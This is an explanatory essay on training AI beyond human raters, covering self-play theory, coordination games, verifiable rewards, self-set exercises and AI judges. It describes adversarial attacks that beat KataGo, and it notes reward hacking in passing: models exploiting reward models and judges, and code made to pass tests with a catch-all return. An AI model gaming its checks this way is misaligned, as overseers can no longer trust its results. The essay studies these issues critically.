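DeepMind's statements about where the approach applies vary. The AlphaGo Zero paper calls it "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both can see everything. A year later, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) dropped the zero-sum condition and referred to potentially any perfect information game. In its 2017 announcement, DeepMind hoped for progress on structured problems such as protein folding and new materials, where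 an experiment can supply the score. To extend the approach to areas where no game exists, researchers have to construct one. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had one language model write training tasks and solve them, and found it critical to base the tasks on existing documents. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues more broadly for learning from the consequences of actions.

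### Why a copy is a good opponent but a poor guide to people

The zero-sum condition matters because of a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let x be the first player's strategy, which may include random choices, y the second player's, and u(x, y) the first player's average result. The second player's result is then −u(x, y). In any finite two-player game of this kind,

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y)

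The left side is the best result the first player can guarantee, however well the opponent replies. The right side is the lowest result the second player can hold the first player to. The two sides are equal, and their shared value is the minimax value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors this value is 0, and a player guarantees it by choosing each option a third of the time.

There can be only one such value. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose a game has two equilibria, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). Since x₁ is a best reply to y₁, u(x₁, y₁) is at least u(x₂, y₁). Since y₂ is a best reply to x₂, and the second player wants u to be low, u(x₂, y₁) is at least u(x₂, y₂). So u(x₁, y₁) is at least u(x₂, y₂). Swapping the labels gives the reverse, so the two values are equal. It also follows that x₁ and y₂ form an equilibrium with each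 other, so a player who has learned one equilibrium does just as well against an opponent who has learned another.

A program that reached this target would therefore get at least the minimax value against a world champion, a beginner or another program, without any information about people. Knowing an opponent's habits could help it improve on that minimum by winning by more, or more often. This is the best argument for taking people out of training, and it applies to a large class of problems.

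It fails when the players have to coordinate. Suppose two drivers meet on an empty road, and each chooses a side without seeing what the other does. Both receive the same result:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1 (they pass) | −1 (they crash) |
| Keep right | −1 (they crash) | 1 (they pass) |

If a driver trains against a copy of itself that keeps left with probability q, keeping left earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, and keeping right earns 1 − 2q. If the random starting weights set q to 0.51, keeping left earns 0.02 and keeping right loses 0.02. Training then raises q, which increases the advantage of keeping left, until the driver always keeps left. If q starts at 0.49, the driver ends up always keeping right.

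Both drivers finish with a perfect score against their own copies, but the first scores −1 on a road in France. More training or a larger network would not fix this, because nothing in the game distinguishes left from right. The correct side depends only on which side the people on that road drive on.

The missing evidence may be tiny, though. A glance at the traffic or a sentence from the highway code would supply it. Twenty unrelated conventions of this kind allow about a million equally good combinations, and 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the one people use. Knowing which questions to ask might be harder. The driving example shows that self-play needs information about people in such cases, but it gives no reason to expect that the information must come from a large workforce of raters.

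### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

The minimax argument describes where self-play should end up, but real programs may not get there. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains against its latest copy can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a real program had come close to one.

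They chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which is trained much as AlphaZero was. They froze a copy of it and trained an adversary solely to beat that copy. The adversary had access to the network's output for any position but not to its weights, and during games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It exploited the scoring rule by leaving a few stones inside territory that KataGo controlled, and KataGo passed as if the game were won. Human players would normally have agreed that those stones were dead, but they still counted under Tromp-Taylor rules, so KataGo got no points for that territory and lost.

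Wang and colleagues patched KataGo against that attack because it could be dismissed as a technicality, then tried again with a second adversary. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet the adversary played Go badly and lost to human amateurs.

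Researchers measure this kind of weakness as exploitability, the amount by which the best possible opponent's average score exceeds the minimax value. If the players take each colour equally often, the minimax value of Go is 0, because any advantage one colour has under perfect play cancels out. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an opponent that wins 97.3% of its games averages about 0.95. KataGo was far above human level, but its exploitability at that setting was therefore at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

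A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned the attack. Without computer help, the expert beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

KataGo's developers responded by adding some human judgement to its training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way, many of them written by hand. This stopped the original adversary. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a new adversary that won 56% of games against the May 2024 version searching 65,536 positions per move. They also found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

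Tseng and colleagues tried two defences of their own. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The last adversary still won 42% of the time at 65,536 positions per move. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, won 81% at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had some effect. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. That program lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it.

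Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo's developer said this of two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. Beginners easily learn to defend against the ring, but the programs learned to stop one version and then lost to the next. With the type of network ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays an equal opponent with the same way of judging positions has little reason to explore situations that both misjudge. AlphaGo Zero's training included random noise to encourage unusual moves, but noise is unlikely to produce a large ring of stones.

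This is good evidence that agreement between copies can hide a mistake, even in a game with exact rules and an undisputed winner. It is weaker evidence that human raters are necessary. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the flaw, and a machine found it. Adding positions written by people didn't remove it either. A judge with different blind spots exposed the mistake, and such a judge can be a person or a program.

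Defenders of self-play can also reply that blocking any fixed attack takes little computing, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect the program from all of them. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, which suggests that faster ways of finding them would help. Tseng and colleagues also point to training methods that keep a varied population of opponents or aim more directly at an equilibrium. These methods have worked in other games, but the team did not try them on Go. They would bring the program closer to the minimax target without human help, but would not determine which side the driver should choose.

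### Playing with people instead of against them

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested the cooperative case with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, then plate and deliver it. Both earn the same reward for each soup. Much of the difficulty is in staying out of each other's way and guessing which job the partner will do next.

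The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others with a model of human players, built by imitating recorded games, as their partner. The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people, because their play relied on a partner acting as they would. Agents trained with the human model generally did better with real people, though the advantage varied between kitchens.

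Carroll and colleagues explain the result with the same contrast between competition and cooperation. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can safely assume a perfect opponent, because a weaker one can only make the game easier. But assuming a perfect partner in a shared task is dangerous, because the agent may wait for a dish that its partner never brings and so deliver no soup.

A later experiment strongly supported the defenders of self-play. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained many self-play agents separately and saved versions from different stages of training, including unskilled ones. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them, using no data from human play. In the game Overcooked, the new agent did better with people than agents trained with a model of human play did, and people preferred it as a partner.

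In the driving example, this means practising with some drivers who keep left and some who keep right, and learning to watch before choosing a side. The agent still uses evidence about people, but gathers it on the road instead of receiving it in training. That works when the agent can see how other drivers behave and the first few seconds are harmless. It won't work when the first mistake causes a crash, or when the agent can't tell from people's behaviour that they are unhappy with the result.

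Diplomacy is a harder test than Overcooked. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, all moving at the same time, and it is difficult to get far without another player's support. The game is zero-sum because the total to be won is fixed, but the two-player theorem does not apply with seven players. Several players can ally against one, and their choice of allies depends partly on habit. Researchers often use no-press Diplomacy, a version that forbids conversation, so players have to signal through their moves.

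In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained agents called DORA with no human data. DORA became superhuman in a two-player variant of the game, which is consistent with the theorem. In the seven-player game, it learned a style of play that was incompatible with that of agents initially trained on human games. An agent of either kind did badly in a game with six of the other. The researchers took this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has more than one equilibrium, and concluded that self-play alone may not be enough to reach superhuman strength in the game.

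This comparison is close to a controlled test of the minimax argument, because the game and the general method stayed much the same while the number of players changed. Its main weakness is that most opponents were programs that imitated people rather than actual people.

The follow-up included human players. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained a model to imitate human moves. They then used self-play with a modified goal:

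adjusted result = expected result − λ × (distance from the imitation model's play)

With λ at zero this is ordinary self-play, and with a very large λ it is pure imitation. The penalty has the same form as the RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model, but its purpose here is to keep the agent near the conventions that human players share while letting it play better within them. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, ranked first and third by Elo rating.

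Nobody has shown that human data is indispensable even in Diplomacy. Training with a sufficiently varied population of partners might work there as it did in Overcooked, although seven players with a huge choice of moves allow far more conventions than two cooks in a kitchen, and no population could include them all. Diplodocus did use human data, but this came from games that people had played online for their own enjoyment, and no human raters had to score the moves. Such records were enough because the rules of Diplomacy define winning. Records of how people play could not have shown what people would want from a system whose goal was still undecided.

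## Replacing the rater with a checker

The rules of Go and Diplomacy determine the result of a finished game, so no one has to judge the play. Few tasks outside games have such rules, but many have consequences that someone can measure, such as whether a program runs or a patient recovers. If developers can turn these results into rewards, they may not need people to rate the actions that led to them.

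### The argument from consequences

Silver and Sutton make an ambitious version of this case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Expert raters usually judge an action, such as a health assistant's advice, before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement. A system that learns from such judgements can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate, so their understanding limits its performance.

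Silver and Sutton argue that a reward from the environment, which they call a grounded reward, would remove the limit set by raters' judgment. A good strategy would score well even if no expert had seen its merits in advance. They also argue that suitable signals are plentiful, and list dozens, including cost, exam results, energy consumption, profit and likes.

Here is an invented example, in which a fitness trainer rates three exercise plans before anyone tries them:

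| Plan | Trainer's rating (out of 10) | Fall in resting heart rate after six months (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 6 |

A system that learns from the ratings will choose plan A, however long it trains, while one that learns from the heart rates will choose plan C.

The ceiling is real, but it is higher than Silver and Sutton sometimes suggest. People can often recognise a good plan that they would never have thought of, so a system can do better than its raters could, as long as they recognise the improvement when they see it. Silver and Sutton's stronger claim later in the essay, that agents trained on human judgements "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", therefore doesn't follow.

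Measuring consequences can also be slow and expensive. Suppose plan B lowers the heart rate by one beat more than plan A, and individual results have a standard deviation of five beats. An experiment would need nearly 400 people on each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would take six months, while the trainer's ratings take a few minutes. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from the physical world is slow, but consider this a possible safety benefit because it may limit how quickly AI can improve itself.

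A grounded reward can still come from a person. Silver and Sutton's examples include a user who reports whether a cake was tasty or how much a headache hurts. They emphasize that the report comes after the consequence. The user's report replaces a hired expert's judgment of the recipe, but the person who eats the cake still has to say whether they liked it.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" concedes that maximising one fixed signal doesn't seem to produce a general-purpose assistant that people can steer. It sketches a system in which a neural network chooses and combines signals to suit each user's request. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken, and the user's occasional reports of how satisfied they were would correct it. A small amount of human data could then guide a large amount of autonomous learning. If a watch records heart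 rate once a minute and its owner gives one rating a week, the system gets about 10,000 readings for each rating.

So even under this argument for moving beyond human raters, people stay in charge of the goal, but they can give far fewer ratings and give them after seeing the results.

Silver has since left DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia, describe a system that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining. That goes further than the essay, which credits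 human data with giving language models their breadth and hopes to combine that breadth with self-discovery. The investment shows how seriously some people take the idea, but isn't evidence that it works.

### Rewarding right answers

Mathematics and programming suit this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a checker can grade an answer in seconds. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an influential demonstration of it in 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the model in detail.

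Training started with a pretrained language model and skipped the usual stage of imitating human demonstrations. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with reasoning followed by a final result. For math questions, a program compared the result to a stored answer. For coding questions, the program ran the code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places, but no rule covered what the reasoning contained.

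The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward, r, to the others in its group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 follow the format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to about 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

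The run lasted 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total, and no person rated any of them. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Newer models do much better, but the result showed that a language model could greatly improve its reasoning without human examples of how to reason.

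People had still collected the questions, stored answers and test cases, and the model had read an enormous amount of human reasoning during pretraining. The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds that some web pages in the model's training text contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to the team, pretraining enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then identified the good ones. AlphaZero, in contrast, started from random weights.

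### What DeepSeek added back

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. The checker never penalised any of this, since a correct answer earned the same reward in any mixture of languages.

To make DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, Guo and colleagues first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. During reinforcement learning, they added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The reward slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable answers. They then trained the model on reasoning and other material, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also used reward models for helpfulness and safety.

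The scores show the effect. R1-Dev1 is an intermediate version from early in this process:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1-Dev1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Arena-Hard (quality of open-ended answers) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 92.3 |

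The conversational examples made the model much better at following instructions but, at first, much worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the small number of examples. Later training recovered most of the loss, but the finished model still scored below R1-Zero on the olympiad and the science test. This somewhat supports the claim that imitating people can limit a model's performance, although R1 went through too many changes for us to identify the cause from the table.

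Some of the Arena-Hard gain may come from fitting the model to the kind of AI judge that scores the test. DeepSeek used an AI judge to build the 66,000 comparisons that trained its helpfulness reward model, and it took the prompt format for that judge from Arena-Hard.

DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them during long training runs. For general requests it had no good alternative, so it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. Where it had no reliable signal, it used human annotators to create examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

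Guo and colleagues therefore expect machines to surpass people at any task that a checker can evaluate effectively, however complex it is for people. They say reinforcement learning remains an open problem for tasks such as writing. If they are right, human raters would remain useful mainly for tasks where nobody can build a checker.

### Models that set their own exercises

R1-Zero still needed people to supply the questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this need by having one language model both set programming exercises and solve them. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the output the program produces from that input. The model must work out one of these from the other two.

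Suppose a program returns the second-largest number in a list, so the input 4, 9, 2, 7 gives the output 7. In one version of the exercise, the model is given the program and the list and must predict the output. In another, it is given the program and the output and must find a list that produces it, such as 7, 8. In a third, it is given examples of inputs and outputs and must write the program. In each case, a program executor can check the answer by running code.

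The model also earns a reward for setting useful exercises. If the solver's success rate on an exercise is s, then

reward for setting it = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

If the model attempts each exercise eight times, an exercise it solves twice scores 0.75, and one it solves once scores 0.875. An exercise it always or never solves scores zero. The formula therefore favours the hardest exercises the model can sometimes solve, and these get harder as the model improves.

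The resulting system scored an average of 1.8 points higher across mathematics and coding than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-curated problems. One version with 7 billion parameters improved by 10.9 points in mathematics, although all its exercises were about code. Larger models gained more. "Zero data" here means no further data after pretraining, so this system also began with a great deal of human knowledge.

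The executor determines only what a program does. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a version based on Meta's Llama model occasionally wrote worrying things in its reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". The rewards depended on answers and format, so they did not discourage such reasoning.

In SPADE, a 2026 system, Liu and colleagues gave a language model more control over writing its own training tasks. The model writes a complete environment as a program, including the rules, the reward and the code that checks success, and also writes a hint. The model's reward for designing an environment is the solver's average score with the hint minus its average score without it. If the solver averages 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without it, the reward is 0.5. The reward is zero for an impossible task, because the hint doesn't help, and for a trivial one, because the solver doesn't need the hint.

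Liu and colleagues applied this to a model with 30 billion parameters. Averaged over eight tests in mathematics, science, code and reasoning, it scored 5.3 points higher than the best model trained on a fixed set of environments. This is good evidence that a model can build useful checkers for its own training. But the hint doesn't guarantee that a checker is right. If faulty code accepts only a wrong answer and the hint reveals that answer, the designer earns a high reward for a bad exercise. The evidence that enough of the exercises were sound comes from the separate tests.

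Wan and Chen (2026) faced the problem of defective exercises in *LONGZERO*. They wanted a model to practise answering questions it had written itself about long collections of documents. A model that reads long texts poorly can't be trusted to write correct questions about them, so they had the model first write a short list of facts, a question and its answer, and then expand the facts into long documents. A program keeps the question if the answer still appears in the text.

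One of Wan and Chen's models, with 4 billion parameters, answered 69% of its own questions correctly on every attempt and failed 13% on every attempt. They discarded both groups because the model could learn nothing from them. Many of the failed questions they inspected were faulty, for instance because two documents gave conflicting facts. Discarding the failed group therefore removed bad questions along with some that were merely too hard. Training on the remaining 18% raised the model's average on five outside tests from 54.7 to 57.4. An 8-billion-parameter model gained only about one point.

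In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two networks without any human text. Both started from random weights, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did. One network writes small programs in a very simple programming language, and the other learns to predict the bytes those programs produce.

The hard part was deciding which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues reward programs whose output would push the learner further in the direction of its recent progress. They decided against rewarding output that was hard to predict, because random bytes are as hard to predict as anything and teach the learner nothing. They chose their rule after trying several on a small scale, so here too people judged what was worth learning.

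The learner got steadily better at predicting real text, images and speech with more computing power. Progress was much slower with programs drawn from a fixed random distribution, so adapting the exercises to the learner helped. The researchers used real web text and DNA sequences to choose settings such as the learning rate, but never to train the networks.

This training transfers general structure, such as repetition and nesting. It could not teach the model who the president of South Africa is, or which side of the road people drive on in France, because neither fact follows from the mathematics of programs. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed raise a related objection in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, where they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator. They want agents to keep learning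 from the world itself. That would supply the missing facts, but someone would still have to decide which signals to reward.

### Choosing what to measure

The fitness example shows how much that decision matters. Suppose a developer gives one point for each beat by which resting heart rate falls, one for each extra thousand steps a day, and two for each extra hour of sleep. One user could follow either of two plans:

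| | Walking plan | Swimming plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in resting heart rate (beats per minute) | 2 | 4 |
| Extra steps a day | 4,000 | 0 |
| Change in sleep (hours) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Score | 5 | 5 |

The walking and swimming plans tie. If the developer doubles the weight on steps, walking wins 9 to 5, but if the developer doubles the weight on heart rate instead, swimming wins 9 to 7. Even perfectly accurate measurements wouldn't settle which weights are right.

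Once a system optimises the score, the score may also stop measuring progress towards the goal. Beta blockers, a common type of heart medicine, lower resting heart rate without making anyone fitter. A user with a sprained ankle could raise the score by walking on it. An expert would object to both before any harm was done. This is an advantage of the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to leave behind.

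They answer that the user's feedback would correct the reward, much as people revise the goals they set for one another when they notice someone gaming them. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Feedback should work well for the sprained ankle, because the user feels the pain and complains. It works less well for harm that appears years later, that the user mistakes for progress, or that falls on somebody else.

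A system that ultimately aims at the user's satisfaction also can't do better than what users appreciate after living with the results. This doesn't matter for the taste of a cake, where the user's opinion is the goal. For the user's health, it is a limit much like the one Silver and Sutton set out to remove, though probably a higher one, since the user has seen what happened.

### Code that passes its tests

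Software seems better suited to checkers because programmers already write automatic tests. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result to the expected one. If a function crashes when given an empty list, a programmer can write a test that passes it an empty list and checks that it returns zero.

An AI system can pass that test with a proper repair or by adding a line that returns zero whenever anything goes wrong, which would hide every future error in the function. More tests would expose this trick, but they would not stop a system from copying 200 lines of code from elsewhere in the project, since the copy does exactly what the original does. A test can also be too strict, for example by rejecting a correct repair because an error message is worded differently.

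Maintainers decide which changes a software project accepts. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has found that maintainers would reject many AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, therefore grades changes on whether a maintainer would accept them.

A maintainer who judges a code change is partly predicting facts. Code that is hard to understand will probably cause more errors later, so an AI developer could in principle reward a system for changes that cause few errors over the following year. That would be a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense, but it would take a year to arrive, and by then other people's changes would have affected the result. Even ordinary software tests were slow enough to discourage DeepSeek from using reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering tasks,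 and R1 improved little on them over the company's previous model.

Other objections are about what the project should be. Even if a feature works perfectly, a maintainer may refuse it because few users want it and somebody would have to look after it. No later measurement could show the refusal was a mistake unless people first agreed on what the project was for.

### What a formal proof settles

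Mathematics has the strictest checkers. A mathematician or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program then checks whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the proof passes, the theorem as written is true, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

A checker is an excellent source of rewards. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and, by interacting with a proof checker, generated about 100 million more, which is more than any group of raters could have read.

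In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of them, roughly 325, came with computer-checkable proof code. Nobody has to read those proofs to know whether the formal theorems are true. The other 400 or so still need a reader, human or machine, to look for mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

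Readers of the checked proofs still have to confirm that the formal theorem states what the manuscript claims in ordinary language. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. A theorem about differences between natural numbers may therefore be true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other, in which case it applies to nothing.

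Checking that a formal theorem matches its ordinary version takes much less work than checking the whole proof. A proof may run to thousands of lines while the theorem and its new definitions take up a page. An expert who reads that page carefully can rely on the proof checker for the rest. AI models can also help with the comparison, but it requires a judgement about meaning, which the proof checker doesn't make.

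The checker also does not measure whether a theorem is important. It would accept an endless series of sums such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3. Mathematicians value results that answer an old question, connect two fields or explain why something is true, and they often disagree about how valuable a result is. A developer who wanted to reward a model for important theorems would need mathematicians' judgement, or another model's prediction of it.

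## AI systems that rate themselves and each other

A model that predicts which theorems mathematicians will find important is an example of an AI judge. Developers can use AI judges on almost any task that has no checker. They cost much less than people and might remain useful when people can no longer keep up. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues argue in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) that superhuman performance will ultimately require training on problems whose solutions people may not know, so models will have to assess their own answers.

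The case for AI feedback depends on four claims:

1. Judging an answer is easier than producing it.
2. AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.
3. Training a model on its own ratings, or on another model's, improves it.
4. The improvement continues without correction from outside.

The case for removing human raters altogether depends most on the claim that AI systems can keep improving without outside correction, which is also the claim with the weakest evidence.

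### Judging and producing

Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. If it tries the prime numbers in order, it has to test 24 of them to reach 89, the first that works. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. Researchers call this difference in effort the generation-verification gap. Shafayat and colleagues expect it in mathematics, games and tasks where an agent has to reach a stated goal.

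One way to measure the gap is to have a model write several answers to each question, have a judge pick one, and compare the accuracy of the picks with the average accuracy of all the answers. If the picks are right 70% of the time and the answers overall are right 60% of the time, the gap is 10 points. A judge that picks at random has a gap of zero on average.

Judging an answer is barely easier than producing one when the task is to recall a fact. A model that has an outdated name for South Africa's president will be no better at picking the right name from a list. A web search would fix this, but the correct answer would then come from the search, not from the model's own judgement. Judging can also be little easier than producing when the task involves a long document. To confirm that a summary of a 300-page report leaves out nothing important, a judge has to read the report, which is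 most of the work of writing the summary.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how much faster experts can judge professional work than produce it. It describes OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote from their own work. An expert took about seven hours on average to complete a task, and a little over one hour to compare two finished versions. The comparisons weren't very reliable, since two experts who judged the same pair agreed only about 71% of the time.

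A judge used for training has to pick out good answers more often than the model already produces them, not just judge quickly. This is easy to arrange for factoring and hard for recall, so success with AI feedback on mathematics is weak evidence that it will work on everything else.

### How often AI judges agree with people

OpenAI used 220 of the GDPval tasks to compare an AI judge with experts. For each task, experts in the occupation saw a professional's work and a model's work without labels and said which was better. OpenAI also trained an experimental grader, based on its GPT-5 model, to make the same comparisons. A verdict counts as 1 if it favours the model's work, 0 if it favours the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. If H is an expert's verdict and A the grader's, then

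agreement = average of 1 − |H − A|

Patwardhan and colleagues report that the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time by this measure, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

The raw scores make the grader look closer to the experts than it is, because a grader that tossed a coin would score 50%. Experts score 20.8 points above that level and the grader scores 15.7 points above it, so the grader achieves about three-quarters of the agreement that experts reach beyond chance.

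A judge could also agree with experts more often than the 71% of the time that they agree with one another. If every comparison has a right answer, nobody declares a tie, and experts make their mistakes independently, experts who are each right 82% of the time would agree with one another about 71% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with them 82% of the time. On the same assumptions, the grader would be right about 74% of the time. Real experts share training and habits, and some comparisons depend on taste, so these figures are only illustrative.

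Agreement also depends on which model's work is being graded. Patwardhan and colleagues found it highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If experts prefer the professional's work 85% of the time, two graders who each picked it at random 85% of the time would agree about 75% of the time. As models approach the standard of professionals, chance agreement falls and more of the comparisons are close.

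The grader did worse on the work of capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour answers like their own. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 tasks that the grader could not grade reliably, and they still recommend human experts as the main method of grading. Other testers have tried to depend less on any one judge. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that in June 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced the single AI judge in its version of GDPval with a rotating panel of three. A panel should reduce the effect of one judge's quirks, but not of a mistake that all three make.

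Length, formatting and tone can still mislead newer judges. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 150 pairs of answers where this could happen. Random guessing would get 50% right. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without a rubric and from 64% to 84% with one. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved the most, from 36% to 75%.

These pairs were unusually hard by design, so the scores don't show how well the judges rate ordinary answers. The scores matter because a model can learn to exploit its judge's errors during training, as it can with a reward model. AI judges may agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other on a typical sample, yet judge poorly the answers a model writes after a thousand steps of training against them.

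### Training on AI ratings

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022, to make a chatbot less harmful without having people label harmful answers. It started from a model that RLHF had already made helpful, and a collection of prompts, many of them by human writers, that were meant to provoke harmful answers. The procedure had two halves. In the first, the model corrected itself:

1. The model answers a prompt, such as a request for help reading a partner's private messages.
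2. It receives one of the written principles and criticises its own answer in that light. It might observe that the answer helps someone to invade another person's privacy.
3. It rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism, and may repeat this with other principles.
4. The developers train a model to imitate the rewritten answers.

In the second half, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge chose the one that better fitted a principle. A reward model trained on these choices then scored answers during reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

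During training, the AI judge replaced people only in deciding which answer was less harmful, so "no human labels" applies only to harmlessness training. The reward model also learned from human comparisons of how helpful answers were. People wrote the principles, and human raters compared the finished models.

In 2023, a Google team led by Harrison Lee compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) more directly with training on human feedback. The team trained models to write summaries and chatbot answers. One version learned from people's comparisons of pairs of outputs, and the other from comparisons by a ready-made language model, with the rest of the training much the same. Human raters preferred both versions to the starting model by similar margins, and they rated the one trained on AI feedback harmless more often. The method also worked when the AI judge was no larger than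 the model being trained, so the gains didn't depend on feedback from a larger model.

In 2024, researchers at Meta published work on self-rewarding language models, in which one model both writes answers and judges them. Their model wrote several answers to a prompt, scored them against written criteria, and learned to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. It improved over three rounds on a test that another AI model graded. The researchers had first trained it on human examples of good answers and of judging. Chu, Jeon and colleagues accept in *J-Zero* (2026) that this method can work, but warn that a judge that labels its own training pairs may reinforce its own biases.

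The models in this earlier work are far behind current ones, but its methods remain in use. Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a written constitution. Chu and colleagues call reward models the de facto standard for training on tasks without a checker, and an AI judge can supply the comparisons used to train a reward model, as one did for DeepSeek-R1. Developers also often give the judge a rubric, and the scores that Yu and colleagues obtained with and without one support this practice.

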